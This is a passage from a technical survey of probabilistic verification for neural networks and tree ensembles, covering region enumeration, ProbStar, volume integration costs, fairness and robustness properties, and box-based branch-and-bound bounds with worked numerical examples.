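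Forests remained much easier at larger radii. At radius 0.2, without splitting, the 13 non-robust points took an average of 134.7 seconds and the 64 robust points took 0.2 seconds. Splitting in random order reduced the average for the non-robust points to 103.7 seconds. At every radius, the sampled order took 23 to 36 seconds longer than the random order for non-robust and nearly robust points, so the sampling itself seems to add a roughly fixed amount of time.

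### Why a larger radius costs so much

Across all 100 points, the unsplit network problems took an average of 71 seconds at radius 0.1, 298 at 0.15 and 939 at 0.2, so doubling the radius multiplied the time by about 13.

A larger neighbourhood crosses more of the hyperplanes at which units switch on or off. If four first-layer units switch within the neighbourhood, they divide it into at most 15 regions, while eight units can divide it into as many as 93. The later layers and the prior divide it further. Bound propagation also starts from wider intervals, so it can show that a unit stays on or stays off throughout the neighbourhood for fewer units.

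Even at radius 0.2, each neighbourhood is tiny compared with the whole input space. A cube from −3 to 3 in each direction contains about 99% of the inputs, and covering it takes $15^3 = 3{,}375$ cubes of radius 0.2. The verifier could work out the exact acceptance probability in each cube from the probability that the decision differs from the one at the cube's centre, and adding up the cubes would give the exact probability that the network accepts an input. At 939 seconds per cube, this would take about 37 days. The estimate is rough, because test points cluster near the middle of the space and other places may be easier. But it suggests that verifying a global property of this network is impractical in everyday use, even with three inputs.

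The experiment may also have been relatively easy. The published formula for the true labels contains a misprint, but the sizes of its matrices suggest that a single plane separates the two classes. A network trained on a complicated boundary might have more regions near that boundary, and the test points near the boundary are the difficult ones.

### ProbStar

ProbStar, a method introduced in 2023, also enumerates the linear regions of a network, but it keeps track of them in a different way. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar by a centre $c$, a matrix $V$, a list of inequalities $C\alpha \leq d$ and a normal distribution for the vector $\alpha$. It represents the points

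$$x = c + V\alpha \quad \text{with} \quad C\alpha \leq d,$$

and its probability is the probability that $\alpha$ satisfies the inequalities.

A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns $x$ into $(Wc + b) + (WV)\alpha$, which has the same form with a new centre and matrix. When a ReLU unit could be on or off, the method splits the set in two and adds one inequality on $\alpha$ to each part. In the part where the unit is off, it also sets that unit's entries in the centre and matrix to zero. The distribution of $\alpha$ never changes, so the method can compute the probability of a set at any layer from its inequalities. At the output, it adds the inequalities that define unsafe behaviour and sums the probabilities of the sets that remain.

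Even with exact enumeration, the sum isn't fully exact, because a general polytope, unlike a box, has no simple formula for its probability under a normal distribution. The method therefore needs numerical integration or sampling. *BaB-prob* has the same problem. It proves that its bounds on a branch coincide once no unit is undecided, but in practice it estimates the probabilities by sampling because computing them analytically can be slow with many inputs.

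Li and colleagues ran ProbStar on nine networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The property required that the network not choose "COC" (clear of conflict) as the best action. With parallel computing, ProbStar took between 145 and 747 seconds per network. It dropped every branch with a probability below $10^{-5}$, so it returned an interval for the probability of safe behaviour instead of a single number. For network 2-9, the interval was 0.880 to 0.9997.

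The intervals were 0.046 to 0.120 wide. If their width comes from the dropped branches, ProbStar dropped at least 12,000 of them for network 2-9, since each accounts for less than 0.00001. Following all of these branches would narrow the interval but take longer. For all nine networks, the published time without parallel computing is 8.996 times the parallel time, so one set of times was probably calculated from the other rather than measured.

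The results were much weaker on a controller for landing a rocket, which has nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. The properties concern which way the thrusters push when the rocket tilts. Li and colleagues raised the limit for dropping branches to $10^{-3}$, and ProbStar finished in two to four minutes with parallel computing. The intervals were 0.36 to 0.83 wide, too wide for most purposes, even though this network has only a third as many units as an ACAS Xu network. The higher limit must explain part of the difference, but the wide intervals also show that much of the probability lies in branches that each have a probability below one in a thousand.

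Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, offer ProbStar for networks with piecewise linear activation functions and for control systems that contain learned components.

### Counting unsafe inputs and tracing paths

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) treats verification as counting the inputs that violate a safety property. The paper proves that this problem is #P-complete and gives a method that returns the exact count.

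A count requires a finite set of inputs, so real-valued inputs have to lie on a grid. Five inputs with 1,000 possible values each have $10^{15}$ combinations, and testing a million per second would take about 32 years. An exact counter therefore has to handle whole regions at once, as the other exact methods do. As the grid becomes finer, the share of unsafe grid points approaches the unsafe share of the volume, so the number of regions grows in the same way for counting and for computing the volume. Because of the hardness result, Marzari and colleagues also propose a randomized method with a provable bound on the count. Their experiments on safety-critical benchmarks mainly test how effective this approximation is and how tight the bound is.

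*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, by Converse, Filieri and colleagues, is motivated by the fact that statistical methods can underestimate the effect of improbable inputs. If a network fails on one input in a million, for example, a test with 100,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of finding no failure. Pasareanu's related keynote talk, *On the Probabilistic Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), describes an alternative based on symbolic analysis and applies it to ACAS Xu. Symbolic analysis runs a program on variables instead of numbers and records the conditions that lead to each outcome. Theméthod then measures the set of inputs that satisfy those conditions. For a ReLU network, the conditions are the inequalities of an activation pattern, so this approach also has to enumerate regions and measure each one.

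### When integration becomes the obstacle

With more than a few inputs, measuring even one region becomes expensive. A common way to compute a volume exactly is to cut the polytope into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. The volume of a simplex with corners $v_0, \dots, v_d$ is

$$\frac{1}{d!}\,\big|\det(v_1 - v_0,\; \dots,\; v_d - v_0)\big|,$$

which is easy to compute. The number of simplices is the problem. The simplest way to cut up a cube uses one simplex for every order in which the coordinates can be ranked by size, so it needs 6 simplices in three dimensions, 120 in five, about 3.6 million in ten and $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ in twenty. No one would compute the volume of a cube this way, but the regions of a network rarely have such a convenient shape.

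Shaw and colleagues' tests of their randomized tool, ttc, show roughly where exact integration stops being practical. Each artificial problem consisted of 6 to 42 overlapping polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions, and each tool had one hour, one processor core and 5 gigabytes of memory per problem. The exact tool, vinci, solved 142 problems, or 13%. An older estimation tool, polyvest, solved three more, but it slowed down sharply beyond 12 dimensions or 12 polytopes and rarely finished beyond 20 dimensions or 25 polytopes. Since vinci did no better, exact integration probably reaches its limit in roughly the same range. ttc could handle about 35 dimensions and 40 polytopes.

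On the 142 problems with a known exact volume, ttc's median error was about 6% and its largest was 39%. The settings allowed an error of up to 80%, with 80% confidence. When Shaw and colleagues reduced the permitted error to 10%, ttc solved only two fewer problems, but at least one result was off by more than 10%.

These errors are small for a randomized method, but the program lacks the underlying algorithm's guarantee. A guaranteed volume estimate would take on the order of $10^{16} n^3$ steps in $n$ dimensions. For $n = 20$ that is $8 \times 10^{19}$ steps, or about 2,500 years at a billion steps per second. The program stops when its estimate seems to have settled, which Shaw and colleagues list among their compromises for speed. They make a similar compromise in sampling, taking $n$ random-walk steps where the theory requires about $10^{10} n^2$.

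Randomized volume computation would mainly help with ReLU networks that have tens of inputs, where exact integration fails. It would help less with large numbers of regions, because much of ttc's advantage comes from working with overlapping polytopes directly, and a network's regions do not overlap. A network with 10,000 regions would also have 240 times as many polytopes as the largest test problem. ttc computes plain volumes, so a normal prior would require a different integration step.

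Limited numerical precision can also make seemingly exact results wrong. Shaw and colleagues left out a standard collection of solver problems because vinci and polyvest treated very thin regions, for instance $10^{-7}$ wide in one direction, as flat, with zero volume. Trained networks can also have very thin regions, wherever two units switch at almost the same place. Missing one such region causes a negligible error, but a verifier that misses many could return a probability that is too low without warning.

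### The largest cases

The table lists the largest cases by number of inputs and units. The income classifier is the one that Morettin and colleagues monitored during training. All exact values are relative to a piecewise-constant prior. The times for the robustness problems are averages over all 100 test points without splitting.

| Inputs | ReLU units | Property | Result | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
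| 3 | 16 | group fairness of an income classifier, over the whole population | exact value | – | Morettin and colleagues |
| 3 | 96 | decision changes within 0.1 of a test point | exact value | 71 s | Morettin and colleagues |
| 3 | 96 | decision changes within 0.2 of a test point | exact value | 939 s | Morettin and colleagues |
| 5 | 300 | collision avoidance network does not choose "COC" | interval 0.05 to 0.12 wide | 145 to 747 s | Li and colleagues |
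| 9 | 100 | rocket controller corrects a tilt | interval 0.36 to 0.83 wide | 117 to 225 s | Li and colleagues |

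## How does the property change the cost?

For the same model, one property can take only a few additions to compute while another is infeasible. For forests, the biggest difference is between properties about the average output and properties about whether the output crosses a threshold. For networks, computation time depends largely on how much of the input space the property covers and how many copies of the model its formula contains.

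### Averages are easier than thresholds

If five one-test trees are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 votes, and each casts its votes with probability 1/2, the average total is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.5 votes. To find the probability that the total reaches 10, the verifier has to count the combinations of trees whose votes add up to at least 10.

The average of a sum of tree outputs is the sum of their averages, even when the trees share features and their votes depend on each other. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to show that the expected output of a random forest or boosted ensemble can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent. The computation is also manageable with dependent features if the probability of a box is easy to compute under the prior, as it is with a density estimation tree.

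An auditor could therefore compute exactly how much a boosted model's average score differs between men and women, even with hundreds of trees. The difference in average scores does not determine the difference in acceptance rates. If everyone in one group scores 7.5 and the other group is split evenly between 0 and 15, both groups average 7.5, but with a threshold of 10, nobody in the first group is accepted and half of the second group is.

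The variance is also easy to compute, because it only involves pairs of trees. In the example it is 13.75. Given the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality implies that the total reaches 10 with probability at most 0.69. The true probability is 0.31, so the bound is loose.

Higher moments, which are averages of powers of the output, would narrow it. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) computes them exactly when the model and the prior are both circuits of a certain kind that split up the variables in the same way. The time for the $k$-th moment grows with $k^2$ times the product of the two circuits' sizes. If the circuits split the variables differently, the problem is #P-hard. Moments are also not a shortcut to threshold probabilities. The vote has 16 possible totals, so recovering its whole distribution from moments alone takes 15 moments.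 With finely graded votes, the number of totals can double with every tree.

Averages become hard as soon as the model applies a sigmoid to its total. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the average output of a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, is #P-hard even if all inputs are equally likely. The five-tree vote shows why. Let $s$ be the total and let the model output

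$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(s - 9.5)}}.$$

This is below 0.0001 for totals up to 9 and above 0.9999 for totals of 10 or more, so its average is almost exactly 10/32. Multiplying by 32 and rounding gives the count. A verifier can drop a final sigmoid when the property is a threshold on the output, but not when the property is an average of the output.

### The average output of a ReLU network

For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, the average output has a closed formula however many inputs there are. The sum inside hidden unit $i$ is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, with some mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the output is $d + \sum_i \beta_i \max(0, h_i)$, where $h_i$ is that sum, its average is

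$$d + \sum_i \beta_i \left[\mu_i\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) + \sigma_i\, \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) traces the formula for a single unit to Frey and Hinton (1999), and *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) gives a short derivation. Write $h = \mu + \sigma z$ with $z$ standard normal. The unit is on when $z > -\mu/\sigma$, which has probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, so the $\mu$ term contributes $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. The $\sigma z$ term contributes $\sigma$ times the integral of $z\,\phi(z)$ from $-\mu/\sigma$ to infinity. That integral equals $\phi(\mu/\sigma)$, because the derivative of $\phi(z)$ is $-z\,\phi(z)$. For example, a unit with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma =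 2$ has a mean output of $0.69 + 0.70$, or about 1.40.

Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, add an exact formula for the variance, which requires one two-dimensional normal integral for each pair of hidden units. They checked both formulas against sampling on networks with 12 hidden units that estimate the condition of lithium-ion cells. With 1,000 times as many samples, the difference between the calculated and sampled means shrank by a factor of 32. Sampling error alone would shrink by the same factor ($\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$), so the test gives no sign of an error in the formula for the mean.

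The formula works for the average output, but not for the probability that the output is at or below a threshold. The one-layer network $f$ from earlier has $m$ units, and its output is zero exactly when $x$ lies in a given polytope. Computing its average output takes $m$ evaluations of the formula, one per unit. The probability that $f(x) \leq 0$ is the probability that $m$ correlated normal variables are all at most zero. That probability has no general closed form, and we can't compute it by treating the units separately.

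A second hidden layer causes the same difficulty even for the average, because it can act as a threshold on the first. Let $f$ be the output of a network with one hidden layer and add two more units to form

$$g(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, f(x) - t + \varepsilon) - \max(0,\, f(x) - t)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Then $g$ is 1 where $f(x) \geq t$ and 0 where $f(x) \leq t - \varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the average of $g$ is nearly the probability that $f(x)$ is at least $t$, so a general formula for the average output of networks with two hidden layers would also give threshold probabilities for networks with one.

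Thompson and McCrory note that one could instead treat the signals entering each layer as normal, but the result is then approximate. The error can be large. For example, let $x$ be standard normal, let the first layer compute $h = \max(0, x)$, and let the second compute $\max(0, -h)$. The second layer always outputs 0, but treating $h$ as normal gives it an average output of 0.086. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) approximates deeper networks differently, by replacing the layers before and after one chosen ReLU layer with linear functions.

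The formula also depends on the normal prior. Suppose the inputs are the five yes/no features of the vote, with total $s$. Then $\max(0, s - 9) - \max(0, s - 10)$ is 1 if the total reaches 10 and 0 otherwise, so the average output of this two-unit network is 10/32. With yes/no inputs, computing the average is therefore as hard as counting, even with one hidden layer. The average score is easier to compute for a binarized network with a single hidden layer. It is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the neurons fire, and with independent bits each probability takes about $n^2$ steps.

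### Local and global properties

A property that covers only a small neighbourhood is easier to verify because most units can't switch on or off within it. If each input moves by at most $r$ from the centre, a unit's weighted sum moves by at most $r(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$. The unit can switch only if its sum at the centre is within this distance of zero.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, weights of 1 and no constant, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. For 1.4% of points, the unit can switch on or off within a radius of 0.01. This rises to 14% at radius 0.1 and 27% at radius 0.2. In a layer of 32 such units, an average of fewer than one, about four and about nine units respectively remain undecided. If the property covers the whole input space, all 32 units remain undecided.

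This advantage disappears when many inputs may all move at once. With 784 weights of 1, the sum can move by 78.4 at radius 0.1, while its standard deviation across inputs is 28, so nearly every unit is undecided at nearly every point. To keep an image property local in this sense, one has to limit the change to a small patch or a few pixels, or choose a much smaller radius.

### Group fairness

Demographic parity compares the rate at which a model gives a positive decision $c$ inside a protected group $M$ with the rate outside it. Morettin and colleagues write the ratio as four integrals:

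$$\frac{WMI(M \wedge c,\, w)\,/\,WMI(M,\, w)}{WMI(\neg M \wedge c,\, w)\,/\,WMI(\neg M,\, w)}.$$

Only the two integrals that contain $c$ involve the model. The other two are the shares of the population inside and outside the group, which depend only on the prior and usually take little computation. Suppose 20% of the population belongs to the group, accepted members make up 6% of the population, and accepted non-members make up 40%. The acceptance rates are then $0.06/0.2 = 0.3$ for members and $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for non-members, and their ratio is 0.6.

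Computing the two remaining integrals need not take twice as long as computing one acceptance probability. If the model does not use group membership as an input, its regions are the same for both groups, so the verifier can enumerate them once and integrate each group's density over them. It must still cover the whole input space, however. The models that *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* took from the FairSquare benchmark have one to six inputs, and the neural networks among them have at most two hidden units.

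A stricter definition, equality of opportunity, compares only people who are qualified for the positive decision. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) gives a hiring example in which "qualified" means a grade average above 3.5 or more than 20 years of experience. Verifying equality of opportunity also takes four integrals, two of which again depend only on the prior.

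If the precondition concerns the model's output, its own probability also involves the model. In their 2023 paper, Morettin and colleagues propose computing the probability of "if the precondition holds, so does the postcondition" in such cases:

$$P(\text{both hold}) + 1 - P(\text{precondition}).$$

The probability that an if-then statement holds can be misleading when its precondition is rarely true. Suppose a model approves 1% of loans and half of those borrowers cannot repay. The statement "if the model approves the loan, the borrower can repay" then holds with probability $0.005 + 0.99 = 0.995$, although it is wrong for half of the approved loans.

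### Comparing two inputs

Some properties concern how a model treats one input compared with another. To express them, the verifier joins the encoding to a second copy with new variable names. This is called self-composition. If the verifier also copies the prior and multiplies the two weight functions, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the same population. Morettin and colleagues encode three properties in this way:

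| Property | Precondition | Postcondition | Parts with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | $x$ and $x'$ are less than $\varepsilon$ apart | same decision | model and prior |
| Monotonicity | $x < x'$ | $f(x) < f(x')$ | model and prior |
| Robustness to noise | $x' = x + n$ | same decision | model only |

In the last row, the noise $n$ has its own distribution. Linear inequalities must be able to express any distance used, which allows the largest difference in any one feature but rules out the ordinary straight-line distance.

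Individual fairness measures the probability that two similar applicants get the same decision. The lender's model approves credit scores above 0.5. If two scores are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, they are less than 0.01 apart with probability $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$, and they are that close but on opposite sides of 0.5 with probability 0.0001. Two applicants whose scores are less than 0.01 apart therefore get the same decision with probability $1 - 0.0001/0.0199$, or about 0.995.

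The robustness of the same model was only 0.98, because robustness required every score within 0.01 to get the same decision, whereas individual fairness, as encoded here, considers one random neighbour. A property that covers every neighbour is harder to compute from pairs of regions, because the verifier has to find all the inputs with at least one violating partner. The sets of inputs it gets from different pairs can overlap, so it can't just add their probabilities.

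Self-composition doubles the number of units and, in the general case, the number of inputs. The two copies can be in different regions, so the number of region pairs is at most the square of the number of regions. For a network with three inputs and two layers of eight units, the bound rises from 8,649 to about 75 million. For three layers of 32 units, it rises from $1.65 \times 10^{11}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{22}$. Each integral also covers six dimensions instead of three, and the simplest way to divide a cube into simplices produces 720 of them instead of 6.

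For individual fairness, the actual number of combinations can be much smaller, since a small $\varepsilon$ leaves only pairs of regions that are close to each other. Properties in which only one feature changes are also easier, because the two copies share all the other inputs and the verifier adds only one variable. The bound for the smaller network is then about 6.3 million. If the changing feature has only two values, the verifier needs no extra variable, because the first value determines the second.

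The forest of 20 eight-leaf trees on three features has up to 108,288 cells. Checking a change in one feature involves at most 5.2 million combinations, which takes about five seconds at a million per second. Checking a change in all three features involves up to 11.7 billion, which would take more than three hours.

For a single tree, the verifier only has to check pairs of leaves, which means a million pairs for a tree with 1,000 leaves. For example, one tree accepts if $x_1 \leq 0.3$ and otherwise only if $x_2 > 0.5$, with both features uniform. When $x_2 \leq 0.5$, which has probability 0.5, raising $x_1$ past 0.3 turns acceptance into refusal. Two random values of $x_1$ lie on opposite sides of 0.3 with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so raising $x_1$ has the wrong effect for $0.42 \times 0.5 = 21\%$ of pairs of inputs that differ only in $x_1$.

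For trees, the postcondition should allow equal outputs, because two inputs in the same leaf always get the same output and a strict inequality would count each such pair as a violation.

### Several properties of one income classifier

Morettin and colleagues used these encodings to examine two versions of the income classifier with two layers of eight units, one trained on data biased against women and the other on unbiased data. For each version, they used 10,000 examples to train the network and 10,000 to fit the prior, a density estimation tree. Both networks reached an accuracy of 0.9 after about 300 passes through the data.

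The prior for group fairness had to include the person's sex, one extra variable that the network does not take as input. The network trained on biased data could still learn to treat women less favourably, evidently because hourly wage carried information about sex.

To measure robustness to noise, Morettin and colleagues assumed that people tend to exaggerate their experience. They added 0 to 15 years, with small exaggerations more likely than large ones, and computed how often the decision stayed the same. The network trained on unbiased data was less robust than the other.

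Morettin and colleagues tested monotonicity with a uniform prior, on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. The network trained on biased data had learned that income rises with each feature, but in the other network the property failed for one feature with probability 0.2. This feature is hourly wage in the text but weekly hours in the figure caption. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* has the same inconsistency, and its caption also attributes the failure to the network trained on biased data. Hourly wage seems more likely, because Morettin and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to ignore it, which could also explain why errors in experience affected this network more.

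The paper describes the result as a failure in 20% of the input volume, but a probability computed with two copies of the network is a share of input pairs. In the tree above, for example, 21% of pairs violate monotonicity, but half of all inputs belong to at least one violating pair. The test also required the output to rise strictly. If the network ignores the wage in part of the input space, some of the 20% could be pairs with equal outputs, a less serious fault than predicting a lower income for a higher wage.

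### Comparing two models

Engineers sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one and want to know how often the two disagree. The verifier encodes both models on the same input, so this property adds no input variables. But the boundaries of both models divide the input space, and the number of regions can be as large as the product of the two models' region counts.

Morettin and colleagues compared the network from their robustness experiment with a forest of eight density estimation trees, which had a test accuracy of 0.88. They again used neighbourhoods of 100 test points and a threshold of 0.1. The three outcomes are the same as for robustness, except that they refer to disagreement between the models instead of a changed decision. The last column gives the running time when the verifier splits the problem into parts, processes them in random order and stops early.

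| Radius | Outcome | Points | One problem (s) | Up to 16 parts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | equivalent | 94 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | nearly equivalent | 1 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.01 | non-equivalent | 5 | 54.1 | 49.6 |
| 0.05 | equivalent | 88 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | nearly equivalent | 3 | 574.4 | 585.1 |
| 0.05 | non-equivalent | 9 | 406.7 | 211.2 |
| 0.1 | equivalent | 78 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| 0.1 | nearly equivalent | 10 | 1,631.4 | 1,623.2 |
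| 0.1 | non-equivalent | 12 | 4,981.4 | 3,100.1 |

At radius 0.1, comparing the network with a forest took 772 seconds on average over all 100 points, without splitting. Checking robustness at the same radius took an average of 71 seconds for the same network and just over one second for a forest of 20 trees. The comparison therefore took more than ten times as long as the two robustness checks combined, even though it used a smaller forest. This is what one would expect if the two models' numbers of regions multiply. The standard deviation for the 12 non-equivalent points was 4,420.8 seconds, so another sample of points could give a very different average.

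The next table shows how each property changes the problem for a model with $d$ inputs. The sizes for forests and networks come from the experiments and calculations so far, except for entries marked "probably", which are extrapolations. Every property in the table is easy to verify for a single tree if the features are independent and the distance used for individual fairness is the largest difference in any feature.

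| Property | Extra variables | Copies of the model | Forest | Binarized network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | none | 1 | hundreds of trees | one hidden layer | one hidden layer, normal inputs |
| Acceptance probability | none | 1 | few features or few trees | about 36 input bits | probably 16 units, 3 inputs |
| Local robustness | none | 1 | 20 density trees, 3 inputs | 784 pixels, up to 6 changed | 96 units, 3 inputs |
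| Group fairness | 1 or none | 1 | as for acceptance | as for acceptance | 16 units, 3 inputs |
| Noise or monotonicity in one feature | 1 or none | 2 | 20 small trees, 3 features | probably fewer bits than for acceptance | 16 units, 3 inputs |
| Individual fairness | $d$ | 2 | probably 20 small trees, 3 features | probably half the bits for acceptance | probably under 16 units |
| Local equivalence of two models | none | 1 of each | 8 density trees against the network at right | probably smaller than for robustness | 96 units, 3 inputs, against the forest at left |

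## What is gained by accepting bounds or estimates?

A verifier that only has to check $P \geq k$ can stop as soon as it has a lower bound of at least $k$ or an upper bound below $k$. If $P$ is well above $k$, stopping early avoids most of the work of an exact computation. Random sampling usually takes even less work, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model, but there is a small chance that the verdict is wrong.

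### Bounding a probability with boxes

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a model accepts when $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$. The true acceptance probability is 1/2, and the verifier has to check whether it is at least 0.4.

Over the whole unit square the sum lies between 0 and 2, which settles nothing, so the verifier cuts the square into four. In the lower left quarter the sum is at most 1, and the model accepts everywhere. In the upper right quarter the sum is at least 1, and the model refuses everywhere except at one corner, which has probability zero. In the other two quarters the sum runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so they remain undecided. The acceptance probability is therefore between 0.25 and 0.75. Cutting each undecided square into four again settles half of its area:

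| Grid | Undecided squares | Undecided probability | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.4375 to 0.5625 |
| $n \times n$ | $n$ | $1/n$ | $1/2 \pm 1/(2n)$ |

The model passes at the fourth step, after the verifier has examined 29 squares. With $k = 0.499$ the verifier would have to examine 2,045 squares, and with $k = 0.5$ it would never finish, because the lower bound approaches 1/2 without reaching it.

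*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, a fast tool based on this principle. At each step, PV takes a batch of the most probable undecided boxes and bounds the network's output on each. It adds the probability of the safe boxes to the lower bound, subtracts that of the unsafe boxes from the upper bound, and splits the rest.

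PV bounds the output with CROWN, a form of bound propagation that passes linear functions of the inputs through the network and usually gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. If an input has no upper limit, PV cuts its range at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail has too little probability to matter.

The probability of a box must have a closed form under the prior. It does not when the inputs are correlated normals, so Boetius and colleagues write the inputs as $Ax + \mu$, where the components of $x$ are independent. They add this linear map to the network as an extra first layer and split $x$ into boxes instead.

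To bound a fairness ratio, PV bounds each probability in the formula separately and then combines the bounds. Suppose 20% of the population belongs to a protected group, accepted members make up between 5.5% and 6.5% of the population, and accepted non-members make up between 39% and 41%. The ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates then lies between 0.54 and 0.67. These bounds are enough to show that the model fails the common requirement of a ratio of at least 0.8.

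### When is the method certain to finish?

If the output bounds are valid, PV can give a wrong verdict only because of rounding errors, which the tool does not control. Boetius and colleagues also prove that it always reaches a verdict under two conditions. First, the probabilities must not lie exactly on the threshold, a condition that fails in the example with $k = 0.5$. Second, the network's output must have zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property.

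A ReLU network can break the second condition because it can be constant over a whole region. For example, a one-layer network can have an output that is zero exactly inside a given polytope, and the property to verify can be that the output is at most zero. The proof does not cover this case, but the method would probably still work, because in a small enough box inside the polytope the bounds show that every unit is off.

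The proof also has three requirements for the algorithm. The output bounds must converge to the true output as a box shrinks, every input must eventually be split, and every box with positive probability must eventually be split too. The splitting rule in Boetius and colleagues' experiments doesn't meet the second requirement. It picks the input whose split is expected to bring the largest improvement, so it could pass over another input forever. A variant that regularly splits the longest side instead has the guarantee and performed about as well.

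### Times against earlier tools

FairSquare also computes its bounds with boxes, but it refines them with a logic solver, which is much slower than bound propagation. Boetius and colleagues ran both tools on FairSquare's own benchmark, which has three tiny networks, two fairness notions and three input distributions. On the problems both tools solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657. PV also solved four problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes.

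A second comparison used network 1-1 of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, with small disturbances to two of its five inputs. PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, the symbolic analysis tool of Converse and colleagues. The 33-minute figure comes from the earlier SpaceScanner publication, which used faster hardware and different test points.

The third test measured how often ACAS Xu networks violate a standard safety property on uniformly distributed inputs. Boetius and colleagues describe the tool ProVe_SLR as exact, while ε-ProVe uses sampling to give an upper bound with 99.9% confidence.

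| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 3.61% in 65 s |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 0.73% in 20 s |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min | 4.52% in 57 s |

If the requirement were a violation rate below 5%, all three networks would pass within ten seconds. Computing the exact rate takes between four and twelve hours, even on more powerful hardware. ProVe_SLR's figures are probably exact only for inputs on a fine grid, because a finite number of boxes cannot exactly match a slanted boundary.

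To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data with one to eight input variables. The task is to verify demographic parity between the sexes for a network with ten hidden units. PV finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven variables but took more than an hour with eight. The variables are all discrete, and eight of them give 2.4 billion possible inputs. A program that evaluates a million inputs a second would take 40 minutes to evaluate them all, plus the time to compute their probabilities. For discrete inputs, PV's advantage over brute force is therefore smaller than the comparison with FairSquare suggests.

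Larger networks hardly slowed PV on the four-variable version, even with 10,000 units in one layer. But Boetius and colleagues note that larger networks were no better at this task than small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

### Why boxes fail with many inputs

In the square, the undecided boxes lie along a line. With $d$ inputs, they lie along a surface with $d - 1$ dimensions. Covering that surface with boxes of side $s$ takes roughly $(1/s)^{d-1}$ of them. Each box has volume $s^d$, so their total probability under a uniform prior is roughly $s$. To reduce the gap between the bounds to $g$, the verifier therefore needs about

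$$\left(\frac{1}{g}\right)^{d-1}$$

boxes, even if it splits only where necessary. For a gap of 0.01, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Boxes | Time at a million boxes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | $10^8$ | 100 seconds |
| 10 | $10^{18}$ | about 32,000 years |

With $d$ inputs, halving the gap multiplies the work by $2^{d-1}$, which is 16 for five inputs and 512 for ten. The ACAS Xu results fit this estimate fairly well. These networks have five inputs, so 60 times as much computing should narrow the gap by a factor of $60^{1/4}$, or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, PV's gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for networks 4-3 and 5-8, and by a factor of 7 for network 4-9, which rarely violates the property.

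The estimate assumes that the boundary depends on all the inputs and runs at an angle to their axes. If a model's decision depends only on whether $x_1$ exceeds 0.3, the boundary is parallel to the sides of the boxes, and a single cut at $x_1 = 0.3$ separates the decisions, however many other inputs there are. Boxes suit decision trees so well because each split in a tree also compares one input with a threshold.

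A yes/no verifier can often avoid dealing with the boundary between inputs that satisfy a property and inputs that violate it. If a network satisfies the property everywhere in the input region with some margin, the region contains no such boundary, and the verifier can stop once its bounds are tight enough on every part. A probabilistic verifier has to deal with the boundary whenever the true probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

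### Splitting on units instead of inputs

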